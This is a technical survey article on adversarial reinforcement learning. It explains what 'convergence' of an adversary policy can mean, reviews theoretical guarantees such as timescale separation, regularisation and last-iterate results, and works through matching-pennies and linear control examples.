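# Convergence of adversary policies in adversarial reinforcement learning, and how to judge it

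## Two learners, and four things "stabilised" can mean

Adversarial reinforcement learning is a method for training an automated agent to keep working under hostile or unlucky conditions. Two programs learn at the same time. The protagonist learns a task, such as making a simulated robot walk or landing a spacecraft. The adversary is rewarded when the protagonist does badly, so it learns which disturbances do the most harm. Developers hope this training will help the protagonist cope better with faults and deliberate attacks outside the simulator.

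That hope depends on the adversary's strength. Withstanding a weak opponent proves very little, so developers need to know whether the adversary has finished learning. In most machine learning, they would stop training when the score curve levels off. With two learners, a level curve is harder to interpret because the adversary may have found its best attack, it may be stuck on a poor one, or both learners may still be changing in ways that offset each other in the score.

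In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives a description of its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number (the reward). A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, often with some randomness. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt at the task, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to raise the expected return. The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action.

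A zero-sum Markov game adds a second player to that model. Both players act at every step, their actions together determine the reward and the probability of each next state, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, write the last condition as r¹ = −r² for every state and pair of actions.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its name and basic form. The paper addresses robots trained in simulation, where friction and mass never quite match the real machine. Pinto and colleagues thought it infeasible to list every way a simulator might be wrong, so they took an idea from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance they might meet. The idea is that an error in the model behaves like an extra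 force on the body. Unexpectedly high friction, for instance, resembles a force at the contact points against the direction of motion. A second agent that learns to apply damaging forces can therefore stand in for many modelling errors.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* tested this on five simulated bodies, including a pole balanced on a cart and a one-legged hopper, with 50 training runs per task. On four of the five, the average policy scored higher than the average from ordinary training, even in tests without any disturbance. On the easy pole task, the two averages were about equal. The attack learned on that task, which the paper illustrates frame by frame, shows how the adversary's best push depends on how the protagonist can respond. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the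 cart went even faster. A push the other way would have done less damage, because the protagonist could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

### What the adversary controls

Every adversary works within an attack budget, a limit on what it may do, and what counts as the "best attack" depends on that budget. Pinto and colleagues point out that the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning when the adversary has no force available. If its force is unlimited, the protagonist can never succeed and learns nothing useful.

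Applying forces to a body remains a common choice. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues, 2026), the adversary pushes on a simulated lunar lander, tilts its thrust and reduces its engine's efficiency. It can change each disturbance only in small increments during the descent. The lander had already trained under random disturbances, but the adversary still found damaging sequences within the same bounds. The paper describes the game as zero-sum, but the lander is rewarded for progress along a reference path, minus a penalty for thrust, while the adversary's reward is the lander's final distance from the landing pad. These rewards do not sum to zero, so definitions that assume a zero-sum game fit this case only approximately.

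An adversary can also falsify sensor readings without changing the physical world. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) lets an adversary shift the measurements that reach the controller of two simulated wind turbines. The errors can reach 4 metres per second in wind speed, 10 degrees in wind direction, 20 degrees in each turbine's orientation and half a megawatt in power. Each error can change by at most a tenth of its limit per step. The true wind is unaffected, so all the damage comes through the controller's decisions. Here the adversary's reward is exactly the negative of the protagonist's.

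In competitive games, the adversary is the other player, and the rules limit what it can do. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) uses two-player Atari games in which the two sides are interchangeable, so if both play optimally, neither outscores the other on average.

Text is the newest of these channels. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), an attacking language model receives a scenario, an intent and some information about the environment, then writes tasks for a second language model that acts as an agent. The second model attempts the tasks, and both models learn from the outcome. The attack budget can't be stated in newtons or degrees, so the set of permitted attacks is much harder to describe and even harder to search.

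### How the two take turns

Developers can train two learners in one run in several ways, which differ mainly in how long one player's policy stays fixed while the other learns.

With simultaneous updates, both players learn from the same stretch of play, so neither policy stays fixed. In *AgentSafeEvo*, the attacker writes a batch of tasks from each starting scenario, the defender attempts every task several times, and both models update on the resulting scores. Quick and colleagues also include a version of simultaneous updating, with a separate network and optimiser for each side.

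Alternating update blocks put the learning in sequence. Pinto and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Start both policies from random parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Let the pair play, and update the protagonist on the results a set number of times.
3. Freeze the protagonist at its new version. Let the pair play again, and update the adversary a set number of times.
4. Go back to step 2.

The adversary can also be updated first, as in *UACER* (2025). Training in separate blocks takes more steps because the data from one player's training aren't used to train the other. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that earlier alternating methods need twice the number of training steps. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) treat simultaneous training as the limit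 of alternating training, where each block shrinks to about one update. Sharing data makes these small blocks efficient but gives both players a less stable target. The survey adds that developers typically give the adversary the longer block.

When training proceeds in rounds against a frozen opponent, each block is a whole training run. In the simplest case, there is one round. An adversary trains against a finished protagonist, and the protagonist then trains against that adversary, which stays fixed. Schott and colleagues warn that the protagonist can overfit to this one attacker and remain vulnerable to others. The "Arms Race" schedule of Quick and colleagues repeats the rounds. Each new protagonist trains for 250,000 steps against only the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trains against that protagonist. They also run a variant in which the protagonist faces an opponent drawn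 at random from all earlier adversaries at the start of each episode, so that it keeps training against old attacks.

### Why neither problem holds still

Suppose the adversary's policy is frozen. From the protagonist's side, the adversary is then just another part of the environment, and its habits can be averaged into the odds for the next state. Write u for the protagonist's action and w for the adversary's. The chance of moving from state s to state s′ after action u becomes

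P(s′ | s, u) = Σ_w a(w | s) · P(s′ | s, u, w),

where a(w | s) is the probability that the adversary's policy a gives to action w in state s. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, as Freihaut and colleagues note, and standard learning methods apply to it. But the adversary's policy sits inside the formula. Once the adversary learns, the same action in the same state leads somewhere else, and the protagonist's experience describes an environment that no longer exists.

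When the protagonist is fixed, attacking it is also an ordinary single-agent problem. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the construction for an adversary that perturbs the protagonist's actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, give the same reduction for an adversary that falsifies the protagonist's sensor readings. They also explain that fixing this adversary leaves the protagonist with a harder problem, because it still cannot see the true state. They gave some of their agents a network with memory because past readings are useful in that case.

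Learning by one side also changes which states come up. A retrained protagonist may spend its time in situations that the adversary rarely or never met in training, and Schott and colleagues count this among the main limits of a constant adversary. Small steps on both sides reduce these shifts but don't eliminate them, and the two policies can still end up cycling as each adapts to the other, a problem that theoretical work covers in some detail.

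### Measuring the distance from a best attack

Let J(p, a) be the protagonist's expected return when the protagonist plays policy p and the adversary plays policy a. In a zero-sum game, the adversary's expected return is −J(p, a). The protagonist learns to increase J, while the adversary learns to decrease it.

A best response is a policy that does best against one fixed opponent. For the adversary, it is any policy within the budget that minimises J(p, a′) with p fixed. Several policies may tie, but they all give the same return. An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. Zero-sum Markov games with finitely many states and actions always have one, a result that *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) credits to Shapley (1953). A game may have many equilibria, but they all give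 the same return, which is called the value of the game and written V*.

Two quantities then measure how much each player has left to gain:

Adversary gap = J(p, a) − min over a′ of J(p, a′)

Protagonist gap = max over p′ of J(p′, a) − J(p, a)

The adversary gap is the further loss that a best response would inflict on the current protagonist. The protagonist gap is the further return that a better protagonist could collect against the current attack. Neither can be negative. When they are added, J(p, a) cancels:

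Sum of gaps = max over p′ of J(p′, a) − min over a′ of J(p, a′)

This sum is zero exactly when the pair is in equilibrium. Its names include duality gap, used in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and NashConv, used in *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). If the sum is at most some small number ε, neither player can gain more than ε by switching, which gives "near equilibrium" an exact meaning. J(p, a), the quantity a training curve plots, cancels out of the formula.

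The adversary gap is easy to confuse with exploitability, which *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* defines for the protagonist as V* minus the return under a best response. Exploitability compares the protagonist with equilibrium play and does not depend on the adversary in the training run. The adversary gap is also easy to confuse with its regularised version. Chen and colleagues study games in which each player is penalised for deviating from a reference policy, and their best responses and gaps include that penalty. The gap in such a game can be zero even when a more damaging attack exists, if the penalty for that attack outweighs the extra damage.

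When policies are neural networks, nobody can search every policy in the budget, so researchers have to estimate the minimum in the adversary gap, usually by training a new adversary against a frozen protagonist.

### Four meanings of "stabilised"

Authors use "convergence" to make at least four different claims. Pinto and colleagues describe their alternating procedure as running until convergence, but their experiments ran for a preset 100 iterations on the pole task and 500 on the others. Quick and colleagues plot each protagonist's score against the adversary of the same round and take a plateau as the expected sign of convergence. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which pits a driving agent against a generator of dangerous traffic, uses the word to mean reaching an equilibrium, and proves this for an idealised version of the training.

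| What has "stabilised" | Condition | What an observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The return is flat | J(p, a) barely moves from one update to the next | The training curve |
| The adversary's behaviour is still | Policy a takes the same actions in the same states as before | Earlier and later versions of the adversary |
| The adversary is near a best response | The adversary gap is close to zero | The lowest return that any attack within the budget can force on p |
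| The pair is near equilibrium | Both gaps are close to zero | That lowest return, and the highest return that any protagonist can get against a |

Being near equilibrium is the strongest of these. Neither gap can be negative, so if their sum is small, both are small, and an adversary in a near-equilibrium pair is always near a best response. But an adversary can be at a best response even when the pair is far from equilibrium. For example, if a simulated walker falls over on its first step whatever happens, no push can lower its return. Every adversary is then a best response to it and the adversary gap is zero, but the pair is far from equilibrium because a competent walker would do much better.

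A run that stays near equilibrium also has a flat return. The value V* lies between J(p, a) minus the adversary gap and J(p, a) plus the protagonist gap, so if the gaps sum to at most ε, the return is within ε of V*. The adversary's behaviour may still change. Freihaut and colleagues note that the equilibria of a zero-sum game form a convex set, so any blend of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. If there is more than one, an adversary can drift among them without doing any worse, and a test that only checks whether its behaviour has stopped changing would fail a good run.

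We can infer almost nothing about whether the policies have stabilised from a flat return, since both may be changing and cancelling each other's gains. A steadily rising return doesn't reveal much about the adversary either. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), the protagonist's return climbs steadily on four simulated control tasks while the adversary grows stronger throughout. Even when the adversary's behaviour has stopped changing, the return may not be flat, because the protagonist may still be improving against the same attack. That attack may also be a poor one, since an adversary can stop changing because its learning rate has decayed to almost nothing or because it has stopped trying new actions.

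An adversary can stay close to a best response while its policy and the return both keep changing. This can happen when the protagonist keeps improving and the adversary keeps up. A lot of useful training probably looks like this, and someone waiting for the return curve to flatten would mistake it for failure.

### A worked example: 100, 60 and 20

A flat return and an unchanging adversary can mislead even when seen together, though together they are much more persuasive than either alone. Suppose a protagonist earns an expected return of 100 when nothing attacks it and 60 under the attack the adversary has learned. The return has been level at 60 for a long time, and the adversary's actions have not changed either. Another attack within the same budget would lower the return to 20, but the adversary has never tried it.

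If 20 is the lowest score that any permitted attack can cause, the adversary gap is 60 − 20 = 40. Someone reading the curve would conclude that attacks lower this protagonist's score by 40 points, when the worst attack lowers it by 80.

The run may never correct the mistake. An adversary that learns by small adjustments changes its attack only when a slightly different one works better. If every small change to the current attack leaves the protagonist with more than 60, the adversary keeps that attack, however good the distant alternative is. The protagonist then gets no practice against the other attack. More training of the same kind would lengthen the flat part of the curve and leave the weakness in place.

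The protagonist gap measures how much better another protagonist could score against the attack in use. If none could score above 60, the protagonist gap is zero, the gaps sum to 40, and the value of the game lies between 20 and 60. If one could reach 75, the protagonist gap is 15 and the sum is 55. The adversary gap is 40 in both cases.

Those numbers are invented, but Zhang and colleagues measured the same pattern on a simulated four-legged body called Ant. A conventionally trained agent averaged 5,687 without any attack. An established attack on its sensor readings, guided by an estimate of future return, lowered that to 4,934, a loss of about 13 per cent that could be mistaken for robustness. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning against the same frozen agent, under the same limit on sensor error, lowered the average to −872. Such attacks could make the agent move in the wrong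 direction, whereas earlier strong attacks had mostly stopped it moving. If the first attack had been the adversary in a training run, its gap would have been at least 5,806 points. The gap could be larger because a neural network trained by trial and error may not find the worst attack, which is why Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they name theirs.

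## What theory proves about convergence in adversarial games

In the 100, 60 and 20 example, the adversary failed because its policy did not change. Two learners can also fail because they keep adjusting to each other indefinitely, as a very small game can show.

### Two learners going in circles

In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. The protagonist wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Let x describe the protagonist's policy on a scale from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), with 0 for an even chance, and let y do the same for the adversary. The protagonist's expected return is then

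f(x, y) = xy.

The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, because any other policy has a habit that the opponent can exploit.

Suppose both players learn by gradient steps. Each one works out how the return would change if it changed its own number slightly, then moves a short way in the direction it prefers. With simultaneous updates and a step size of 0.1, the rule is

new x = x + 0.1y
new y = y − 0.1x

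Squaring both lines and adding them cancels the cross terms and leaves (new x)² + (new y)² = 1.01(x² + y²). The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of about 1.005 at every step and doubles in about 139 steps. Each player's step would improve its payoff if the opponent's strategy stayed fixed, but the opponent updates its strategy too.

Alternating updates, in which the adversary responds to the new x instead of the old one, stop the growth but not the circling. The quantity x² + y² + 0.1xy stays constant, and the pair travels round a closed oval in about 63 steps. Starting from x = 0.5 and y = 0, the return swings between about −0.13 and 0.12. But its moving average over 63 steps stays within 0.001 of −0.006, so a developer who smooths the curve over that window sees an almost flat line while both policies keep moving. The gaps show that the policies are not converging.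 The adversary's best response lowers the return to −|x|, and the protagonist's raises it to |y|, so the sum of the two gaps is |x| + |y|. On this orbit, the sum stays between 0.5 and 0.73 however long the run continues.

Longer update blocks don't solve the problem. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) works through matching pennies when each player trains to a best response before the other updates. Both policies then flip between always heads and always tails. At the end of every adversary block, the adversary gap is zero and the return is −1. Plotting one score per round, as Quick and colleagues do for their wind turbines, would give a flat line even though the adversary reverses its attack every round.

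### Average iterates and last iterates

Although the alternating pair never reaches equilibrium, its average does. Each step changes x by 0.1y, so the changes over T steps add up to 0.1 times the sum of the y values, and

average of y = (final x − first x) / (0.1T).

On the orbit above, x never moves by more than about 1, so after 1,000 steps the average y is within about 0.01 of zero. The same argument works for the average x. This is average-iterate convergence, in which the average of all the policies in the run approaches equilibrium. The run doesn't have last-iterate convergence, the stronger property that the current policies themselves approach equilibrium.

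Many theorems about games guarantee only that the average of the policies converges. In matching pennies, playing the average policy is the same as picking one of the policies at random. This isn't true in general for tasks with many steps. If one adversary pushes a walker left twice and another pushes it right twice, averaging their action probabilities at each step produces an adversary that often pushes once in each direction, which may do no harm. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) point out in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* that averaging relies on convexity, and that the return of a Markov game is not convex in the policies. One safe way to average is to draw one saved policy at the start of each episode and keep it until the end. If a developer deploys only the final policy, a theorem about averages guarantees nothing about it.

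Some update rules do make the last iterate converge in simple games. In the extragradient method, each player computes a trial step, then updates from its original point using the slopes at the trial point. On xy with step size 0.1, this multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 0.995 each step. Daskalakis and colleagues found that the method also converged in experiments on small Markov games. They couldn't prove that it always would, because the standard condition for such proofs fails even in a game with a single state.

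### Letting the adversary learn faster

The circling depends on the two players learning at similar speeds. Suppose the adversary is so fast that it reaches a best response before the protagonist takes its next step. In matching pennies, it shows tails whenever x is positive and heads whenever x is negative. The protagonist is then maximizing −|x|, its return under the worst attack. Starting from 0.5, x reaches zero in five steps of 0.1 and then stays within 0.1 of it. The adversary does not settle, because it switches between heads and tails whenever x changes sign.

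Researchers call this timescale separation. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) compares it with four alternatives on rock-paper-scissors. The protagonist remained exploitable when both players took gradient steps and when both played best responses, whether they updated simultaneously or alternately. It came close to zero exploitability only when it took gradient steps against a best-responding adversary.

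Computing a full best response between every two protagonist steps is expensive. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient steps are enough if the adversary's are much larger. Their theorem covers zero-sum Markov games with finitely many states and actions, under these conditions:

- Each policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state, and both players mix in some random exploration.
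- Each player estimates its gradient from complete attempts, seeing the state, its own actions and the rewards.
- Every step has at least some fixed chance ζ, greater than zero, of ending the attempt.
- A "mismatch coefficient" C is finite. It compares how often play visits a state when one side best responds with how often attempts begin in that state.
- For a target error ε, the slow player's learning rate is proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player's to ε^6.

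Take the protagonist as the slow player, and let p_i be its i-th version. The theorem then says that, in expectation,

average over i of [V* − min over a of J(p_i, a)] ≤ ε

after a number of attempts that is polynomial in 1/ε, C, 1/ζ and the numbers of states and actions. The bracket is the exploitability of version i. The guarantee therefore covers one player, the slow one, and a version drawn at random from the whole run. The last version could be one of the bad ones, although on average no more than a tenth of the versions can have an exploitability above 10ε.

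The theorem guarantees much less for the fast player, the adversary. The proof shows that the adversary's return stays near that of a best response, on average over the run, because otherwise the protagonist would be learning from weak attacks. It does not show that the adversary's policy converges or that the adversary would be hard to exploit. A developer who wants an adversary that is hard to exploit would need another run with the learning rates swapped.

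The proof works because these games have no bad local optima, even though the return isn't convex. Let G be the largest improvement that the gradient predicts for the adversary, and e its exploration rate. Then

adversary gap ≤ C · (G/ζ + 2e/ζ³).

When the gradient is near zero and exploration is low, the adversary must be near a best response, so it can't be stuck at 60 when it could reach 20. This guarantee depends on C, though. If the best attack steers the protagonist into a state where no attempt ever begins, C is infinite and the inequality doesn't limit the gap.

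The learning rates are also far from what a developer would use. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.1 the adversary's rate must be about 32,000 times the protagonist's. Daskalakis and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the exponents of ε in these rates, so the true requirement may be much milder.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to an attacker with partial control. At each step, the attacker's policy chooses the action with a fixed probability, called the attack budget here, and a harmless policy chooses it otherwise. Their theorem bounds the protagonist's exploitability, averaged over its iterates, both when the adversary computes an exact best response and when it only takes larger gradient steps. The theorem assumes policy tables, exact gradients and a finite mismatch coefficient, but it uses discounting and doesn't need a chance of stopping at every step. As stated, it doesn't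 cover last iterates or sampled gradients, though Liu and colleagues write that it extends readily to both.

They also argue that a one-sided guarantee is often all a developer needs, because a developer who deploys only the protagonist doesn't benefit from the attacker also being unexploitable at equilibrium. This is reasonable if the goal is a robust protagonist, but it means that a run can meet these theorems' standard for success even if its adversary never stops changing.

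### Penalties that make the last policy converge

Another way to stop the circling is to penalise each player for moving away from a fixed reference. In matching pennies, give both players the reference value 0.5 and a penalty of strength τ, so that the game becomes

xy − (τ/2)(x − 0.5)² + (τ/2)(y − 0.5)².

The protagonist still raises this quantity and the adversary lowers it. With τ = 0.1 and simultaneous steps of 0.1, the pair now spirals inwards. Its distance from the new equilibrium halves in about 139 steps, the same number it previously took to double.

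But the equilibrium has moved to near x = 0.054 and y = −0.045, where the gaps in the original game sum to about 0.1. Lowering τ to 0.01 cuts that sum to about 0.01, but the step size must also fall or the spiral turns outwards again. With a step size of 0.01, halving the distance takes about 13,900 steps. In this game, reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much training.

For policies that choose among several actions, the update in each state takes the form

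new policy = the u that minimises α⟨g, u⟩ + ατΨ(u) + D(u, p).

Here p is the current policy, g lists the estimated loss from each action, α is the step size, and ⟨g, u⟩ is the expected loss under u. Ψ is the penalty and D measures how far u is from p. A common choice for Ψ is negative entropy, which is lowest when all actions are equally likely. If D is the matching measure, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the rule has an explicit solution: the new probability of action i is proportional to

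(p_i · exp(−αg_i))^(1/(1+ατ)).

The exponent is below 1, so every update flattens the policy slightly and old habits fade unless new evidence supports them.

Ψ and D are easy to confuse because both seem to restrain the policy, but D only limits how much the policy changes in each update, which can't end the cycle alone. For example, the plain gradient step that spirals outwards is the same rule with squared distance as D and no Ψ. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm for training neural-network policies, limits each update much as D does, so using PPO is not by itself a reason to expect the last policy to converge.

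*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) studies both effects in games where players have hidden information, such as poker. Without a penalty, a standard family of learning rules keeps returning close to earlier policies. Changing the rewards makes the rules converge, but to a slightly modified equilibrium. The paper also gives a way to recover the original equilibrium if it is "interior", meaning it uses every action some of the time. In matching pennies, one can recover it by moving the reference to where the run settled and training again. With τ = 0.1, each repetition brings the pair about ten times closer to the true equilibrium.

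### Guarantees for the current policies

A third option is to lower the penalty gradually during training. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses this to prove a convergence result for the policies both players actually play at every step. The players learn from one continuous stretch of play. Each sees the state, its own action and its own payoff, but not the other player's action.

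The method divides play into periods, each lasting until every state has come up at least once. During a period, the estimates of future return stay fixed, so each state is a small game that doesn't change. Both players learn these games under a penalty that rises steeply as any action's probability approaches zero. When the period ends, the method corrects its estimates by a limited amount and reduces the penalty, more slowly if the estimates are lagging. Because the penalty eventually fades to zero, the players approach an equilibrium of the original game.

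After t steps, the sum of the gaps from the worst starting state is at most of the order of

(A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1 − γ)^(9/4) · (t + 1)^(1/4)),

ignoring logarithms. A and B are the numbers of actions, γ is the discount factor, and L is a limit on the expected time to get from any state to any other. The bound holds with high probability at all steps at once. Halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The previous result of this kind, by Cai and colleagues in 2023, required more than 500 times as many. Zhang also cites a proof that, in games with a single state, learners who can't see each other's actions cannot do fundamentally better. Faster rates are possible when they can see them, and a developer running both sides can usually arrange that.

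The bound is still of little use as a stopping rule. With γ = 0.99, two actions for each player and L = 100, the formula gives about 10²² steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, to bring the gaps down to 1 in a game whose returns lie between 0 and 100. Actual runs may converge far sooner, but the theorem provides no way to detect when they have.

A corollary is that if the protagonist's policy converges, for whatever reason, the return of an adversary using this method approaches that of a best response to that policy. A developer using this algorithm can therefore treat a protagonist that has truly converged as evidence that the adversary gap is closing.

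Both results rest on the strong assumption that L is finite under every pair of policies, even terrible ones. A walking robot whose policy makes it fall immediately never reaches the middle of a stride, so no finite L exists for it. The proof is also very recent, and other researchers have had little time to check it. Research on last iterates now also covers games with several players linked in a network, as in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026).

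### The equilibrium claim for PATROL

*PATROL* claims convergence for the kind of neural-network training that developers use in practice. The method keeps K policies for each player. In each round, it pairs every policy with its strongest opponent among the other player's K policies and trains it against that opponent with PPO. At the end, it picks the strongest policy for each player. According to the paper's main theorem, a bounded learning rate is enough for the result to reach an approximate equilibrium, even when the return is neither convex nor concave. The remaining error is the error of the network that estimates returns.

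The proof tracks a quantity E, the return of the strongest available protagonist against the current adversary minus the return of the current protagonist against the strongest available adversary. E is the sum of gaps from the previous section, restricted to the K policies in the population. If E reaches zero, the pair is in equilibrium only if the population contains true best responses. Guo and colleagues assume that a reasonably large K ensures this, but their main experiments use K = 2. They found little sensitivity to small changes in K, but that doesn't show whether either population contains the worst attack. For example, E can be zero at a return of 60 if neither of two adversaries has found the attack that lowers the return to 20.

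The argument that each round brings the pair closer to equilibrium has a weakness too. It needs the inequality

⟨g, p − p*⟩ ≤ J(p, a) − J(p*, a),

where g is the gradient of the return and p* is the protagonist's equilibrium policy. This is the standard inequality for concave functions. The proof derives something similar for two successive policies, which are close together, and then applies it to p*, which may be far away. It gives no reason why the inequality should hold there when the return isn't concave, and those are the cases in which the theorem would be most valuable. The proof also places upper and lower limits on the learning rate. The upper limit falls to zero along with E, and the paper doesn't show that an allowed rate always remains.

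One of the paper's test games shows the difference between a local solution and an equilibrium. The first player chooses x to lower x³ − 9x² − 2x³y², the second chooses y to raise it, and both can choose any value from −50 to 50. The paper lists (6, 0) as the unique equilibrium, but it is only a local solution. The function equals −108 there, and small changes in x raise it, but the first player could lower it to −147,500 by moving to x = −50. A method that converges to (6, 0) has found a point where small changes don't help, like the adversary stuck at 60.

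Guo and colleagues also report that, in experiments, their policies resisted attack better than policies from self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself. That result doesn't depend on the proof, but the theorem gives a developer little reason to assume that a finished *PATROL* run is near equilibrium.

### What neural networks lack

The four guarantees differ in whom they cover and in what they require:

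| Result | Whose policy | Which versions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | The slower learner | Average over the run | Policy tables, start states that cover best responses, a chance of stopping at every step |
| Liu and colleagues | The protagonist, as the slower learner | Average over the run | Policy tables, exact gradients, start states that cover best responses |
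| Zhang | Both players | Every version, including the last | Policy tables, every state within reach under all policies |
| Guo and colleagues | Both players | The point where the run converges | True best responses in the population, an inequality typical of concave functions |

Three of the four assume policy tables, in which changing the policy in one state does not change it in the others. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update that improves the attack in one situation can weaken it in another. The inequality that rules out bad local optima was proved for tables, and Daskalakis and colleagues list even simple linear approximations as future work. There is no general theorem to use instead. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that finding even a local equilibrium is computationally hard when the return has no helpful structure.

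Practical algorithms also differ from the theorems in how they compute gradients. Liu and colleagues' theorem uses exact gradients, while Daskalakis and colleagues allow noisy estimates that are correct on average. Those estimates become erratic when an action is very rare, so Daskalakis and colleagues require constant exploration. Practical algorithms usually rely on a second network to estimate future returns. If that network is wrong, the gradient can point consistently in the wrong direction, and collecting more data from the same situations may not correct it.

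State coverage is even harder to guarantee. A simulated robot has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, and its attempts usually start from a narrow set of them. The most damaging attack may depend on a posture that neither player has produced in training. In that case, a gradient near zero shows only that the adversary has no small improvements left to make in the situations it has encountered.

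Finally, timescale separation needs an adversary that can solve its own problem at least approximately. Some linear control problems have an exact solution, and in Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, Liu and colleagues could find the exact best response by searching the whole game tree. They couldn't do this in RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling match between robots, so they tested the trained protagonist by training a new attacker with PPO, which may miss the worst attack.

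## Linear control problems, where the equilibrium is known exactly

In some linear control problems, standard equations give the equilibrium without any learning, so a developer can compare a trained adversary with it. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used such problems to examine the alternating schedule of Pinto and colleagues. They gave both learners exact gradients, so noisy data and network error could not cause a failure. Training still failed in two ways, and in one the adversary had fully converged.

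### The game and its solution

The system has a state x, such as the position and speed of a machine. At each step the protagonist applies a control u, the adversary applies a disturbance w, and the state changes by the rule

next x = Ax + Bu + Cw,

where A, B and C are fixed matrices. The cost of each step is

xᵀQx + uᵀR_u u − wᵀR_w w.

Cost is the negative of return, so the protagonist tries to lower the total cost and the adversary tries to raise it. The first term penalizes the protagonist for deviations of the state from zero, and the second penalizes it for control effort. The third acts as a soft attack budget. The adversary can attack with any strength, but stronger attacks incur a larger penalty, weighted by R_w. Its best response is the attack that does the most damage after subtracting that penalty.

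Both players use linear policies, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, and learn by adjusting K and L. This restriction does no harm at equilibrium because, under standard assumptions, the game has an equilibrium in linear policies, and the protagonist's equilibrium policy can tolerate even nonlinear disturbances. The total cost is neither convex in K nor concave in L, but every point where both gradients are zero is an equilibrium. The game therefore has no counterpart to the earlier adversary that was stuck at 60, so its failures must have another cause.

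The main example has a single number as its state, with A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = 1, R_u = 1 and R_w = 2.0736. Each step multiplies the state by

m = A − BK − CL = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L.

If the state starts at 1 and m lies between −1 and 1, the costs form a geometric series with the sum

total cost = (1 + K² − 2.0736L²) / (1 − m²).

The equilibrium is K = −5.4957 and L = 0.8834. There m is about 0.36 and the total cost is about 34.0.

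### Stability of the system and stability of learning

In control engineering, "stable" describes the machine being controlled. A pair of policies is stabilising if it makes the state shrink towards zero, which here means m lies between −1 and 1. A protagonist policy K is stabilising if it does this without an adversary (L = 0), which holds for K between about −8.22 and −3.78.

Learning is stable if K and L settle as training continues. They could cycle forever even if every pair of policies they pass through keeps the machine stable. But if the machine becomes unstable, learning ends too, because the state grows without limit, the total cost is no longer well defined, and the players have no gradient to follow. Real hardware may already be damaged by then.

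A stronger condition is that K is robustly stabilising, which roughly means that it keeps the system stable even under the worst attack. Formally, K must be stabilising, and the equation for its worst-case cost must have a solution P for which R_w − CᵀPC is positive definite. The one-dimensional case shows what this means. The adversary would like to push m towards 1 or −1, where the denominator of the total cost vanishes. The smallest L that gets there has size (1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|)/0.15. If the adversary's payment at that L is more than 1 + K², the numerator is negative and the total cost plunges, so the adversary does better by stopping short. The condition becomes

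√(1 + K²) < 9.6 × (1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|),

which holds for K between about −6.66 and −4.95. For larger systems, the equivalent test is that a quantity called the H∞ norm is below 1. This norm is the largest factor by which the controlled system can amplify a disturbance, with states, controls and disturbances weighted as in the cost.

### An adversary with no best response

K = −4.6 lies outside the robustly stabilising range, but a developer who tested this controller without an adversary would see nothing wrong with it, because m would be 0.63 and the total cost about 36.7, not far above the equilibrium cost.

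Zhang, Hu and Başar fixed K at −4.6 and trained the adversary starting from L = 0. Raising L brings m closer to 1, which it reaches at L ≈ 2.47. The adversary's penalty there is only about 12.6 per unit of squared state, compared with 22.2 for the protagonist. The total cost therefore rises without limit as L approaches 2.47, and no best response exists. The updates moved L into the unstable region even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰. Smaller steps cannot help because the gradient correctly points towards a higher total cost at every L up to 2.47.

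### A converged adversary in a failed run

The second example starts at K = −6.6, which is robustly stabilising. The adversary's updates now converge to the exact best response, L = −2.5606, so the adversary gap is zero. The cost rises from about 48.1 to 54.1. The protagonist then begins its own update block against the frozen adversary, and its updates destabilise the system, again even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰ if the block is long enough.

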